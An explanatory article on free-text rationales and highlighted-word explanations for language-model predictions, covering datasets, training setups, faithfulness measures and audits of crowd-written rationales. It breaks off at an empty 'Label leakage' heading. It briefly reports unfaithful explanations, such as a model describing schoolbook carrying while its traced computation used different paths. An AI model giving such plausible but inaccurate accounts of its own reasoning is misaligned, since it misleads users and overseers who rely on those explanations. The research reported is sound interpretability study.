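# Free-text rationales as explanations of language-model predictions

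## What a free-text rationale is and how a model can use one

A free-text rationale is a reason, written in ordinary language, why an input has a certain answer. Many researchers in natural language processing call it a natural language explanation. For example, the multiple-choice question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" has the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A crowd worker justified the correct answer, "have fun", by writing, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

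Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected this rationale and about 8,500 others for the first version of the Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E) dataset. Workers saw the question, the choices and the correct answer, and had to explain why that answer was the most appropriate. A rationale written by a person who has seen the correct answer is called a gold rationale, while one written by a model is called a generated rationale.

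The hamburger question relies on the reader knowing that a meal with friends is usually a pleasant occasion, and the worker's sentence states this knowledge explicitly. An extractive rationale, which marks some of the input's words as the evidence, could point to "hamburger with friends" but could not explain why those words matter. For this reason, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, consider free text useful for reasoning tasks, where an explanation must contain information from outside the input. However, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, allow a free-text rationale any content, style and length, and warn that a model with so few constraints is prone to making things up.

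### The two main tasks

Much of the early research used two tasks. One was CommonsenseQA, the source of the hamburger question, which is a set of multiple-choice questions that call for everyday knowledge. Its first version had about 9,500 questions with three choices each, and a later, harder version had five choices. When Rajani and colleagues began, people answered about 95% of the test questions correctly and the best published model about 55%, so rationales had plenty of room to help.

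The other task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" when the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, if a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, then a man is touching a truck. The label is "contradiction" when the two sentences conflict, as when an adult holds a stick in the premise but walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The label is "neutral" when the premise leaves the hypothesis open. For example, a woman who stands behind a laughing child on a swing may or may not be the child's mother.

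The standard dataset for this task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has about 570,000 such pairs. SNLI's creators took the premises from existing image captions and had crowd workers write one hypothesis for each label, according to *NILE* (2020), a paper on generating explanations for the task. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) later added human rationales to the whole corpus. For the swing example, the worker wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

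### What a model reads and what it writes

A language model first learns general patterns from a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on examples of a particular task. Each example pairs an input with the correct output, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that output more probable. At inference, the parameters stay fixed, and the model has to produce answers for new inputs without being given the correct outputs.

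Rationales can enter this process at several points, which the following notation distinguishes. I is the task input, O is the output (the answer or label) and R is the rationale. An arrow separates what a model reads from what it writes. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) fine-tuned a separate copy of T5, a text-to-text language model with 220 million parameters, for each of five mappings. The table shows the output each copy was trained to produce, using the hamburger question as an example.

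| Mapping | The model reads | The model should write |
|---|---|---|
| I→O | the question and the three choices | "have fun" |
| I→R | the question and the three choices | "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." |
| R→O | the rationale and the three choices, without the question | "have fun" |
| IR→O | the question, the three choices and the rationale | "have fun" |
| I→OR | the question and the three choices | "have fun", followed by the rationale |

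The I→O model is the ordinary case and the baseline for the others. An I→OR model is self-rationalizing because it produces both the answer and the rationale. The I→R and R→O models can also form a pipeline, in which the second answers from the rationale the first writes.

The R→O mapping leaves out the input that IR→O includes, which changes the task. Without the question, the model has only the statement that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time, and it must pick the choice that fits that statement best. Here "good time" is close enough to "have fun", but in other cases the rationale alone cannot settle the answer. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". This explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park", so a reader needs the hypothesis to tell which label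 the rationale supports.

A trained model's rationale can also differ a good deal from the gold rationale. On the hamburger question, the I→OR model of Wiegreffe and colleagues correctly chose "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". This rationale agrees with the answer but mostly repeats it, and it leaves out the everyday knowledge in the worker's version, the link between friends, food and a good time.

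### Rationales as targets and as inputs

The I→R and I→OR models must produce the rationale as a target, and training penalizes them for departing from the gold version. The rationale is an input to the R→O and IR→O models, which read it and must produce the answer. Training an I→OR model raises p(O, R | I), the probability of the correct answer and the gold rationale given the question. Training an IR→O model raises p(O | I, R), the probability of the correct answer given the question and the rationale.

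Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, built a formal framework around this distinction. They add a third role, in which explanations act as a prior that constrains which parameter settings training should favour. Work on free-text rationales has focused mostly on the first two roles. A model trained to read rationales must be given a new one for every new question, unlike a model trained with rationales as targets, which writes its own at inference.

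The usual way to measure what a rationale is worth as an input is the accuracy gain:

accuracy gain = accuracy of IR→O − accuracy of I→O

On the first version of CoS-E, the I→O model of Wiegreffe and colleagues answered 69.16% of the held-out questions correctly. The IR→O model, which also received gold rationales, answered 90.42% correctly, an accuracy gain of 21.26 percentage points. On e-SNLI the gain was only 7.77 points, but the I→O model already predicted 90.95% of the labels correctly, so the gain could not have exceeded about nine points. A small gain can therefore mean either that the rationales are poor or that the model already does well without them. Part of a large gain can come from label leakage, where the rationale reveals the answer.

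Rationales can also make performance worse. When Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced the gold rationales for CoS-E with those from their I→OR model, the result fell 6.21 points below the baseline without any rationale. One cause is that if the writing model wrongly predicts "indigestion", its rationale will tend to support that answer, which can mislead a reading model that might have answered correctly on its own.

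### Plausibility and faithfulness

Accuracy gain measures how useful a rationale is to another model. Two other qualities matter to people who want to understand a prediction. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what led the model to its answer. Most later work follows the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps both and treats utility, whether an explanation helps a person reach a concrete goal, as a separate quality.

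Any rationale can be judged for plausibility, but faithfulness applies only to a rationale that is supposed to account for a model's behaviour. The crowd worker who wrote about hamburgers was explaining why "have fun" is the right answer, not why a model chose it. A model trained to imitate such sentences learns what people consider a good reason for a correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg use this case to distinguish the two qualities. A text generator that learns from human explanations will tend to produce plausible rationales, but nothing in its training guarantees that they are faithful.

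This could happen in natural language inference. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding that a model can label 67% of SNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, when guessing would get about a third. Some words in the hypothesis help predict the label. "Sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions, perhaps because it conflicts with almost anything a person in a photograph might be doing. Suppose a model reads the premise about the man leaning over the truck with the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", answers "contradiction", and adds that a man who leans over a truck is awake. The label is correct and the reason is sound, but if the word "sleeping" alone produced the label, the rationale describes a comparison of the two sentences that the model did not make.

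Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers found two parallel paths in the model's internal computation, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit. When a user asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the account of the two paths may be incomplete, but it clearly differs from the model's own description.

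An error of this kind is harmless in a sum, but it can matter in court. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying rationale to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful rationale may then be the worst possible outcome, because it leads the judge to trust the prediction more than they should. The judge can't detect the problem by reading more carefully. Anyone who needs the rationale doesn't already know how the model worked, so their approval measures only how plausible the rationale is. How to test for faithfulness by other means remains, in Sun's words, "an open validation problem".

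### Explaining to people and teaching a model

Researchers collect and generate rationales for two purposes, both of which Camburu and colleagues named when they released e-SNLI. One is to explain a model to people so that they can decide whether to trust it, which requires the rationales to be faithful. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Anyone who learned this would stop relying on the classifier despite its accuracy.

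The other purpose of a rationale is to teach a model. A rationale used this way does not have to be faithful to anything, as long as it improves the model's answers. Labels alone carry little information. The label "have fun" identifies the correct choice but doesn't explain why it is correct. People learn from explanations as well as examples, and it seems reasonable to hope that models can too. But Hase and Bansal point out that large language models already store a great deal of knowledge and can often infer what a task requires from the input itself. For some tasks, then, human explanations may add nothing to what the model has already learned. For example, a model trained on millions of pages about friends and restaurants may not need an explanation that hamburgers with friends indicate a good time.

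A model can learn to write coherent explanations without becoming more accurate at its task. Hase and Bansal cite four earlier papers that found this when using free-text rationales as targets. In experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues on the first version of CoS-E, accuracy fell from 69.16% for the I→O model to 64.84% for the I→OR model.

Conversely, text that teaches a model well can be hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small language models on questions about which events overlapped in time. They trained each model on correct answers accompanied by one of several kinds of reasoning text. The long step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, gave the best accuracy in three of the four models. Short traces assembled by a program from the relevant facts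 gave some of the worst results. The researchers then asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, to rate the texts on a five-point scale. DeepSeek's reasoning averaged about 3.4 for interpretability, the lowest of the four kinds, while the program's traces scored between about 4.6 and 4.9.

These traces are longer than a one-sentence rationale, and the comparison does not separate the effects of readability and length, so models may have learned more from DeepSeek's text only because it was longer. The comparison is still good evidence that readers' ratings cannot replace a test of what a model learns.

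Teaching a model through its input raises a further problem, which affects the 21-point gain on CoS-E. Gold rationales are written by people who already know the answer, so they wouldn't be available to a deployed model answering new questions. Rajani and colleagues ran a similar test with gold rationales at inference and called it "an unfair setting".

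## Highlighted words versus written reasons

Before most researchers turned to free text, they studied extractive rationales, which are words marked in the input. A model can mark words in any new input without a person's help, and it can learn to do so without human highlights. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that many later systems followed. It used about 1.5 million beer reviews, whose writers had rated aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. One reviewer gave a beer five stars for its look and praised "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A model that predicts those five stars should be able to point to that phrase.

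### How a model learns to highlight

The design has two parts, a selector and a classifier. The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. Sampling from these probabilities produces a yes-or-no choice for every word. The classifier then reads only the selected words and predicts the rating. Lei and colleagues trained both parts together to minimize one cost:

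cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The squared error pushes the selector to choose words from which the classifier can predict the rating. The λ₁ term favours short rationales. The λ₂ term favours unbroken phrases, because a run of neighbouring words adds at most two switches, however long it is.

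The training data doesn't show which words to mark, so the selector has to learn from the cost alone. An average review has about 145 words and so about 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, too many to try them all. The training procedure samples a few, computes the cost of each and shifts the selector's probabilities towards those with lower cost. The selector's gradient is the average of cost(z) × ∇ log p(z | x) over the sampled selections z, where x is the review.

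Lei and colleagues checked the highlights against about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect it described. For appearance, 96.3% of the highlighted words came from sentences about appearance, and the figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%. A model that picked words by attention, the weight a neural network places on each word as it reads, reached 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

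These results depended on carefully prepared data. People who like a beer's look tend to like its smell too, so words about smell can help predict the rating for appearance. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on reviews in which the ratings diverged.

### Faithful by construction, with a caveat

The classifier never sees the words that the selector leaves out, so those words cannot have influenced it directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues count this "certification of exclusion" as a unique advantage of the approach (*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, 2023). Jain, Pinter and colleagues call such systems faithful by construction (*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, 2020).

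Jain and colleagues simplified the training, because learning from sampled word selections is unstable. Their system, FRESH, first trains an ordinary model on the full text and scores each word's importance to that model. It then keeps the highest-scoring words, for example the top 20%, and trains a new classifier on those words alone. Even if the scores misrepresent the first model, the new classifier's predictions are guaranteed to depend only on the selected words, because it reads nothing else.

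However, the selector processes the whole input, so it can predict the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words, which the classifier then only has to decode. Liu and colleagues give the example of a beer review containing the complaint "stale cereal grains". The selector marked only a hyphen, and the classifier correctly predicted a negative rating for aroma. If a selector marks a hyphen in every negative review and in no positive one, the classifier can predict the rating just by checking for a hyphen.

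In an extreme case, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021, *Have We Learned to Explain?*) trained a selector and a classifier together on images of handwritten digits and allowed the selector only one pixel per image. The classifier still identified 96% of the digits. A single pixel carries little information about a digit's shape, but its position can encode the answer. They also proved that this behavior follows from the training objective under certain conditions. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features selects at most one feature.

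Text systems show weaker signs of the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate model to predict a system's decisions from the positions of its highlights, without the words. The model was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design on film reviews (chance is 50%) and 35% for FRESH on news topics (chance is 25%). These results do not prove that the classifiers used the positions, but neither design prevents it.

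A highlight can also look reasonable and still hide the cause of a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and chooses a negative label because of that word. If it has also learned to imitate human highlights, which tend to avoid such reasons, it may mark "disappointed" instead. The classifier then predicts a negative review from "disappointed", and to a reader the error looks like an innocent misreading of one word.

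As one remedy, Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that a model first predicts from the full text, then selects some words, and finally checks that those words alone lead to the same prediction. The highlighted words are then evidence for a decision already made, though not necessarily all of the evidence.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) uses a similar idea in training. A single model learns to classify the full text and, in the same pass, scores each word's relevance to each class. The training procedure makes two altered copies of the text, one that keeps the relevant words and one that removes them, and feeds both back into the model. It rewards relevance scores when the model assigns the correct class to the first copy but not to the second. The model is never trained to classify the altered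 copies, so training does not reward it for learning a code such as the hyphen.

This method matched human highlights better than earlier methods did on film reviews and on scientific abstracts about invasive species. Reading the full text should also protect accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg report that, on film reviews, the design of Lei and colleagues made 22% more errors than a comparable model that read everything, and FRESH made 15% more. But because every word can influence the classifier, the method cannot guarantee that unhighlighted words played no part in a prediction, so researchers have to measure faithfulness instead of building it in.

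### What ERASER collected and measured

In 2019 researchers were still testing such systems on different datasets with different measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven datasets with human highlights into one benchmark. Its tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against source texts and inferring the results of clinical trials from full articles. It also includes CoS-E and e-SNLI, but uses only their highlights, not their free-text rationales. The average input length ranges from 16 tokens (words or punctuation marks) in e-SNLI to 4,761 in the clinical trial articles.

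One group of measures compares a model's highlights with human ones. Token F1, for example, combines two shares: how many of the model's selected words people also marked, and how many of the people's words the model found. A second group tests faithfulness by erasing words. Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted answer when it reads the full input x, and let r be the highlighted words:

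comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model gives "have fun" a probability of 0.9 on the hamburger question. The probability falls to 0.4 when the highlighted words, "hamburger with friends", are removed, and to 0.8 when only those words remain. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.5, and a high value is good because it indicates that the model relied on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.1, and a low value is good because it means the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the original prediction. Both scores call for caution because erasing words can produce text unlike the model's training data. Sun notes that erasing can also remove useful context along with the evidence.

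The first results showed that a model's agreement with human highlights is largely separate from its accuracy. When DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' selector on the human highlights in e-SNLI, its token F1, which measures this agreement, rose from 0.379 to 0.692, while its label-prediction score rose only from 0.903 to 0.917.

Greater agreement with people also did not always mean greater faithfulness. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. On film reviews, its highlights agreed with people less than highlights based on attention did, but LIME's were more comprehensive, at 0.187 against 0.129.

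DeYoung and colleagues considered systems that select words before classifying to be inherently faithful, so for these systems they reported only how well the selected words matched the words people had marked. Low agreement would reveal a selector that marks hyphens. But a highlight on "disappointed" would match the human marks well even if "Iran" had determined the answer.

### Where highlights fall short

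Some reasons are not in the input. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) give the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". Here "they" means the city government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters and not the other way round. The sentence doesn't state that fact, so highlighting "feared violence" would mark the relevant phrase without explaining why "they" means the government. Narang and colleagues conclude that extracting words from the input is "strictly less general" than free text, since a written reason can quote the input and also go beyond it.

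Highlights also cannot easily show how two parts of an input relate. For neutral pairs in e-SNLI, annotators were allowed to highlight only words in the hypothesis. In the earlier example of the child on the swing, they could mark "mother" and "daughter" but not "woman" and "child", which are in the premise. The written reason, that child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother, connects all four words. It also identifies information missing from the premise, which highlights cannot do because they only mark words in the text.

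### The sufficiency assumption

A system that selects words and then classifies them is built on the assumption that the rationale alone is enough to reach the answer. This is often true when the task is to find information in a text. For example, a sentence about a beer's colour in a review is usually enough to determine the rating for appearance. The assumption is harder to defend for a pipeline that writes a free-text rationale and then answers from it alone, because people usually write reasons for readers who can also see the question.

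Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing a model that read only the gold rationale (R→O) with one that also read the input (IR→O). If gold rationales were sufficient, adding the input would make little difference. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| The model reads | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gold rationale alone | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
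| the gold rationale and the input | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Difference in points | 1.05 | 5.58 | 12.21 |

On CoS-E v1.11, the version with five choices, the model that read only the rationale got nearly a third of the answers wrong. A model that also read the question made about two fifths fewer errors. The missing information was in the question, so a better classifier reading only the rationale could not have recovered all of it. Both models were given gold rationales, so the result is an upper bound on what a pipeline could achieve with rationales it generated itself.

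The e-SNLI result looks very different, which Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute to instructions that told annotators to write self-contained reasons. Rationales that could support two opposite labels must therefore be uncommon. Label leakage may also contribute, since a phrase such as "does not imply" suggests a label even to a reader who has seen neither sentence. So the high score shows that the label can usually be recovered from the rationale, but not that the rationale contains a complete argument. It also does not justify assuming sufficiency in other datasets, whose annotators may have had no such instruction.

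Pipelines lose even more accuracy when the rationales are generated. On CoS-E v1.0, Wiegreffe and colleagues' pipeline answered 53.47% of the questions correctly, against 69.16% for the ordinary I→O model. The caveat about selectors applies here too, because the first model must in effect have predicted an answer to explain it, and it can pass that answer on by writing it in the rationale.

### What free text gains and gives up

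A written reason can include background knowledge, connections between words in different parts of the input, and the fact that something is missing. Readers need this information when the answer depends on reasoning and is not stated in the input. In a film review or a clinical trial report, though, the decisive evidence is often a passage that the reader can check directly, so a highlight may be the better choice.

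A highlight cannot invent a fact, because every word in it comes from the input, but it can mislead by omission. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a long review of a book holder that mixes praise and complaints. Highlighting only the word "nice" quotes the review accurately but hides the complaints. A reader who has the original text can notice what the highlight left out, whereas checking an invented fact in a free-text rationale may require another source.

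Highlights are also easier to evaluate, because a program can count the words that a model and a person both marked. Two free-text rationales can share almost no words and both be good, so word overlap is a poor measure of their quality. Narang and colleagues considered human judgement the most reliable test and had five people rate each of 100 examples per dataset.

Faithfulness is also harder to test with free-text rationales. Sun points out that researchers can erase a highlight from the input and observe the effect on the prediction, but a free-text rationale was never part of the input. Training a separate classifier on the rationale alone restores a clear link between the rationale and the prediction, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy.

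### Systems that combine both kinds

Several researchers have tried to combine the precision of highlights with the scope of free text. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system called REXC, which first selects words from the input. A second model, trained to produce everyday knowledge, generates facts about those words, such as that a bicycle race requires bikes. REXC then selects the relevant facts, writes a free-text rationale from them and predicts the answer from the rationale and the input together.

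REXC answered 83.6% of the CoS-E questions correctly. WT5, a model by Narang and colleagues that writes free text without highlights, answered 81.0% correctly. Human raters fully approved 74.3% of REXC's rationales, 53.9% of WT5's, and 74.5% of the human-written ones.

Majumder and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the highlights, approval fell to 45.2%, hardly better than the 44.1% for a version with neither highlights nor added knowledge. The highlights seem to help mainly by directing the search for knowledge to the right words. They do not guarantee that the other words had no effect on the final prediction, because it also uses the full input.

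REXC uses highlights to find better content for a rationale. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, use them to make the rationale more faithful. Their system, G-TEx, works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the label alone.
2. Use that model's attention weights to find the words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases that mattered most.
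3. Connect these words in a graph.
4. Add a layer that passes information along the graph, and train the whole model to produce the label and a free-text rationale.

In tests on three datasets, including e-SNLI, faithfulness improved by up to 12.18% over the baselines. Highlighted pairs of words or phrases helped more when the answer depended on how two parts of the input interacted, while highlighted single words helped more when every input contained the same instruction.

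The test behind the 12.18% gain inserts a word into the input. If the word changes the prediction, a faithful rationale should mention it. G-TEx steers the rationale towards words that influenced the prediction, which is close to what the test measures, so the gain may overstate how much more faithful the rationales are in other respects. Human raters found the rationales less redundant, so the gain probably did not come simply from mentioning more words.

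The choice of attention weights is also debatable. Attention did worse than LIME on faithfulness in ERASER, although Yuan and colleagues cite later work in which attention produced more faithful highlights than other methods. Sun's thesis, which includes G-TEx, also presents CLUE, a fact-checking system. CLUE uses pairs of phrases at inference to guide a model to name, in its rationale, the agreements and conflicts in the evidence that made it uncertain.

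### Highlights from large language models

Large language models can now produce highlights on request, without a trained selector. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four models to classify texts. When a model answered correctly, they asked it to list the words that supported its answer. On short film reviews, the models at first listed about 80% of the words, while people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle then limited each model to the number of words that people had chosen.

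They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For English film reviews, three of the models scored between 0.53 and 0.60 against the human highlights, and the fourth scored about 0.33. On news articles about forced labour, a longer and harder task, scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.44 depending on the model and the type of evidence. On most of the data, highlights computed from the models' internal workings with a standard attribution method agreed with the human highlights hardly more than chance.

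The models' own highlights were therefore much more plausible than the computed ones, but not consistently more faithful. Brandl and Eberle masked the highlighted words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Masking the models' highlights, the computed highlights and the human highlights had similar effects overall. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may highlight differently. But a model that lists its evidence after answering has already read the whole text, so words it didn't highlight may also have influenced its answer.

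## How human-written rationales were collected and what they contain

The first models that wrote reasons had to learn from human examples, unlike the selectors that mark words, so researchers paid people to write them. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues released an early collection for algebra word problems in 2017. Wiegreffe and Marasović count about 101,000 problems in it, with rationales collected partly automatically and partly from crowd workers. Camburu and colleagues considered that setup too specific to mathematics to transfer easily to general language tasks, and built e-SNLI in 2018. CoS-E followed in 2019, and ECQA, a new set of rationales for the CoS-E questions, in 2021.

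### e-SNLI: mark the words, then write the sentence

Each e-SNLI worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and had to explain why the label was right. Workers first highlighted the words that seemed essential, then wrote a sentence using them. They had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment pairs, and at least one in each sentence for contradictions. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, a rule meant to stop them from confusing the two sentences.

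Each explanation had to reuse at least half of the marked words with the same spelling. It also had to contain some unmarked words, because it had to state how the marked words were connected. The web page rejected anything shorter than three words and any copy of the premise or hypothesis.

For entailment, workers had to explain every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise. For contradiction and neutral, one reason was enough, since a single conflict or a single unsupported detail justifies the label. To keep the explanations self-contained, Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

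In all, 6,325 workers took part. They wrote one rationale for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. The paper reports an average of 860 rationales per worker, but that would total about 5.4 million, roughly nine times the number in the dataset. An average a little under 100 would match the dataset's size.

Many workers saved time by pasting both sentences into a fixed frame such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed 56 such frames and searched the dataset for rationales that differed from one of them by fewer than ten edits. They had these rationales, 11% of the total, rewritten.

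The e-SNLI paper measured quality by hand-grading a random sample of 1,000 rationales. A rationale that gave two of three necessary reasons scored two thirds, and an uninformative template scored zero. The overall error rate was 9.62%, but much higher for entailment (19.55%) than for contradiction (9.38%) or neutral pairs (7.26%). Workers had an incentive to keep their answers short, so they often gave only one of the reasons an entailment needed. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also repeats most of the premise, which leaves little to say.

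Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a later analysis that found that 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment, still covered most of e-SNLI after the cleaning. They argue that such patterns are not always a fault, because people naturally explain this task in a few set ways. A worker who uses "X is another form of Y" still has to pick the right two phrases, whereas the banned frames required no choice.

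Word patterns in the hypothesis are often enough to guess a label, but they rarely lead to a correct rationale. In an experiment that supports this, Camburu and colleagues trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the rationale. On the same 100 test pairs, the first got 66 labels right, but the second's rationales scored only 6.83 out of 100.

### CoS-E and ECQA

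The CoS-E procedure was similar but looser. Rajani and colleagues showed workers the correct answer and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Workers highlighted words in the question and then wrote a short reason. The web page required at least one highlighted word and at least four words of explanation, and it rejected text copied from the question or the choices. Afterwards the researchers removed rationales that followed a template, such as saying an answer "is the only option that is correct", and had them rewritten.

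In CoS-E, only one worker explained each question, even in the validation set, so researchers can't compare two people's reasons for the same answer. The first version has 8,560 rationales, and v1.11 has 10,962.

Aggarwal and colleagues made ECQA by collecting new rationales for the questions in v1.11. Each rationale explains why the correct option is right and why the others are wrong. For a question about which island country ferrets are popular in, the CoS-E rationale is "great britain is the ferret populer", while the ECQA rationale explains that Great Britain is an island country where people keep ferrets as pets, that North Carolina is a state, and that a hutch is a type of cage.

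In all three datasets, workers justified an answer that somebody else had chosen. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that a worker who doubts the answer can offer "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". Such doubts may be common. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), three of the researchers tried the tasks themselves and matched the official answer on about 70% of SNLI items and 72% of CommonsenseQA items. Rajani and colleagues noticed that many CoS-E workers argued by eliminating the wrong choices, and took this as a sign that the questions are hard even for people. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having the same person choose the answer and explain it, or at least asking workers whether they agree with the answer they are given.

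Collecting rationales by hand is slow and can be expensive. For *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) paid workers $1 per task just to judge existing rationales. Some researchers have tried cheaper sources. VQA-E, a dataset of questions about images, has about 270,000 rationales that a program made from image captions. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that people found these notably less plausible than the carefully crowdsourced rationales in a similar dataset. They recommend having a second group of workers check and edit the rationales, whether the first draft came from other workers or a program.

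### What the workers wrote

Quality control made a large difference. Hase and colleagues point out that about 20% of the rationales in the five-choice version of CoS-E come from a small set of repeated sentences unrelated to the question. The most common is "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", which one worker probably used as a placeholder. The dataset gives it as the rationale for 529 questions, including one whose answer is that a teacher who dislikes noise during a test is in a classroom. It appears 119 times in the development set, which is held back for evaluating models, and Sun and colleagues judged it valid for only one of those questions.

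Besides the duplicates, some rationales don't explain the correct answer. Narang and colleagues quote a question about a girl who thought that boys had "cooties", for which the gold rationale is "american horror comedy film directed". Even the first version of the dataset, which Hase and colleagues chose for its better quality, includes a question about when people buy more products. The correct answer is "economic boom", but the rationale is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong choices.

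Narang and colleagues accepted a rationale if most of their five raters agreed that it supported the answer. The table compares the gold rationales with those of WT5.

| Dataset | Gold rationales accepted | WT5's rationales accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 16% | 30% |
| e-SNLI | 78% | 90% |

The model did better than people on both datasets, but the human standard on CoS-E was very low, and more than two thirds of the model's own rationales there failed. On e-SNLI, the 78% looks worse than the 9.62% error rate that Camburu and colleagues found, but they gave partial credit and graded ten times as many rationales.

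Narang and colleagues also wrote their own rationales for some CoS-E questions and compared them with the gold ones using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences two texts share. Their rationales scored only 0.51. In e-SNLI, three people explained each test pair, and Camburu and colleagues found that the third person's rationale scored 22.51 against the other two. Narang and colleagues attribute the near-zero score on CoS-E mostly to noisy and low-quality gold rationales.

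In the most detailed audit, Sun and colleagues sorted all 1,221 rationales in the development set of CoS-E v1.11 by whether each one provides background knowledge that helps a reader understand the answer, and whether it reveals the answer to someone who has not seen the question.

| Background knowledge | Gives the answer away | Example question and answer | Rationale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
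| Yes | No | What is untrue of a basketball with a hole in it? Full of air | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" | 4.83% |
| Yes | Yes | Which Spanish-speaking North American country has great coffee? Mexico | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" | 6.72% |
| No | No | Why would a person like a large house? Lots of space | "This word is most relevant" | 43.65% |
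| No | Yes | Where will a cheap book be found? Discount store | "discount shop retail shop" | 44.80% |

88.45% of the rationales provide no background knowledge. One researcher sorted most of the rationales, and three others independently checked 100 items. They agreed well on whether a rationale revealed the answer (kappa 0.84) and less well on whether it provided background knowledge (0.65), which is more a matter of judgement.

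Crowd workers judged rationales more harshly when the comparison was indirect. Sun and colleagues wrote deliberately empty rationales by turning the question into a statement, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants". Workers then chose which rationale they would use to explain the answer to someone without the necessary knowledge. For CoS-E, they rejected both the real and the empty rationale in 92% of cases and preferred the real one in only 3%. For ECQA, they preferred the real one in 73% of cases and the empty one in 9%. Some ECQA rationales are also weak, such as one explaining that adults use glue sticks in offices because "Adults don't go to classroom and school".

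Ratings like these also depend on what the rater sees next to the rationale. When workers compared CoS-E and ECQA rationales for 120 questions, they found background knowledge in 30.0% of the CoS-E rationales and 85.8% of the ECQA ones. When other workers judged the same rationales next to model-written ones, the figures were 45.8% and 62.6%. ECQA scored higher both times, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

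### Label leakage

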